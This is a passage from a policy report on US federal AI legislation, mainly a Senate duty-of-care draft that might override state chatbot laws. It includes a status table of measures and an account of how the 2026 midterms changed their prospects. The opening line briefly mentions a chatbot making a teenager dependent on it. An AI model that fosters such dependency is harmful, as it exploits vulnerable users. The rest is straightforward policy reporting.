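A chatbot that made a teenager dependent on it would not breach such a duty. But the draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws. If the override were broad, states could lose their chatbot laws in exchange for protection against a different danger.

Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

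| Measure | Latest reported stage | Effect on state chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Signed December 2025 | Overrides none itself, but the task force can challenge them in court |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House in June 2026 and went to the Senate | Overrides only those that conflict with it; stronger protections survive |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Should preserve nearly all, though companies may challenge rules that require retraining |
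| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Unknown; a broad version could displace many |

The midterm elections have changed the prospects for all of these proposals. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and have promised to investigate AI companies. Some also want to make it easier for people injured by AI to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would do so.

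The new majority will still need Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. Democrats are also divided on pre-emption; Trahan and Klobuchar have both worked on bills that include it. Unless Congress overrides them in the next few weeks or a court blocks them, the chatbot laws of Washington, Colorado, Connecticut and New York will take effect in January.
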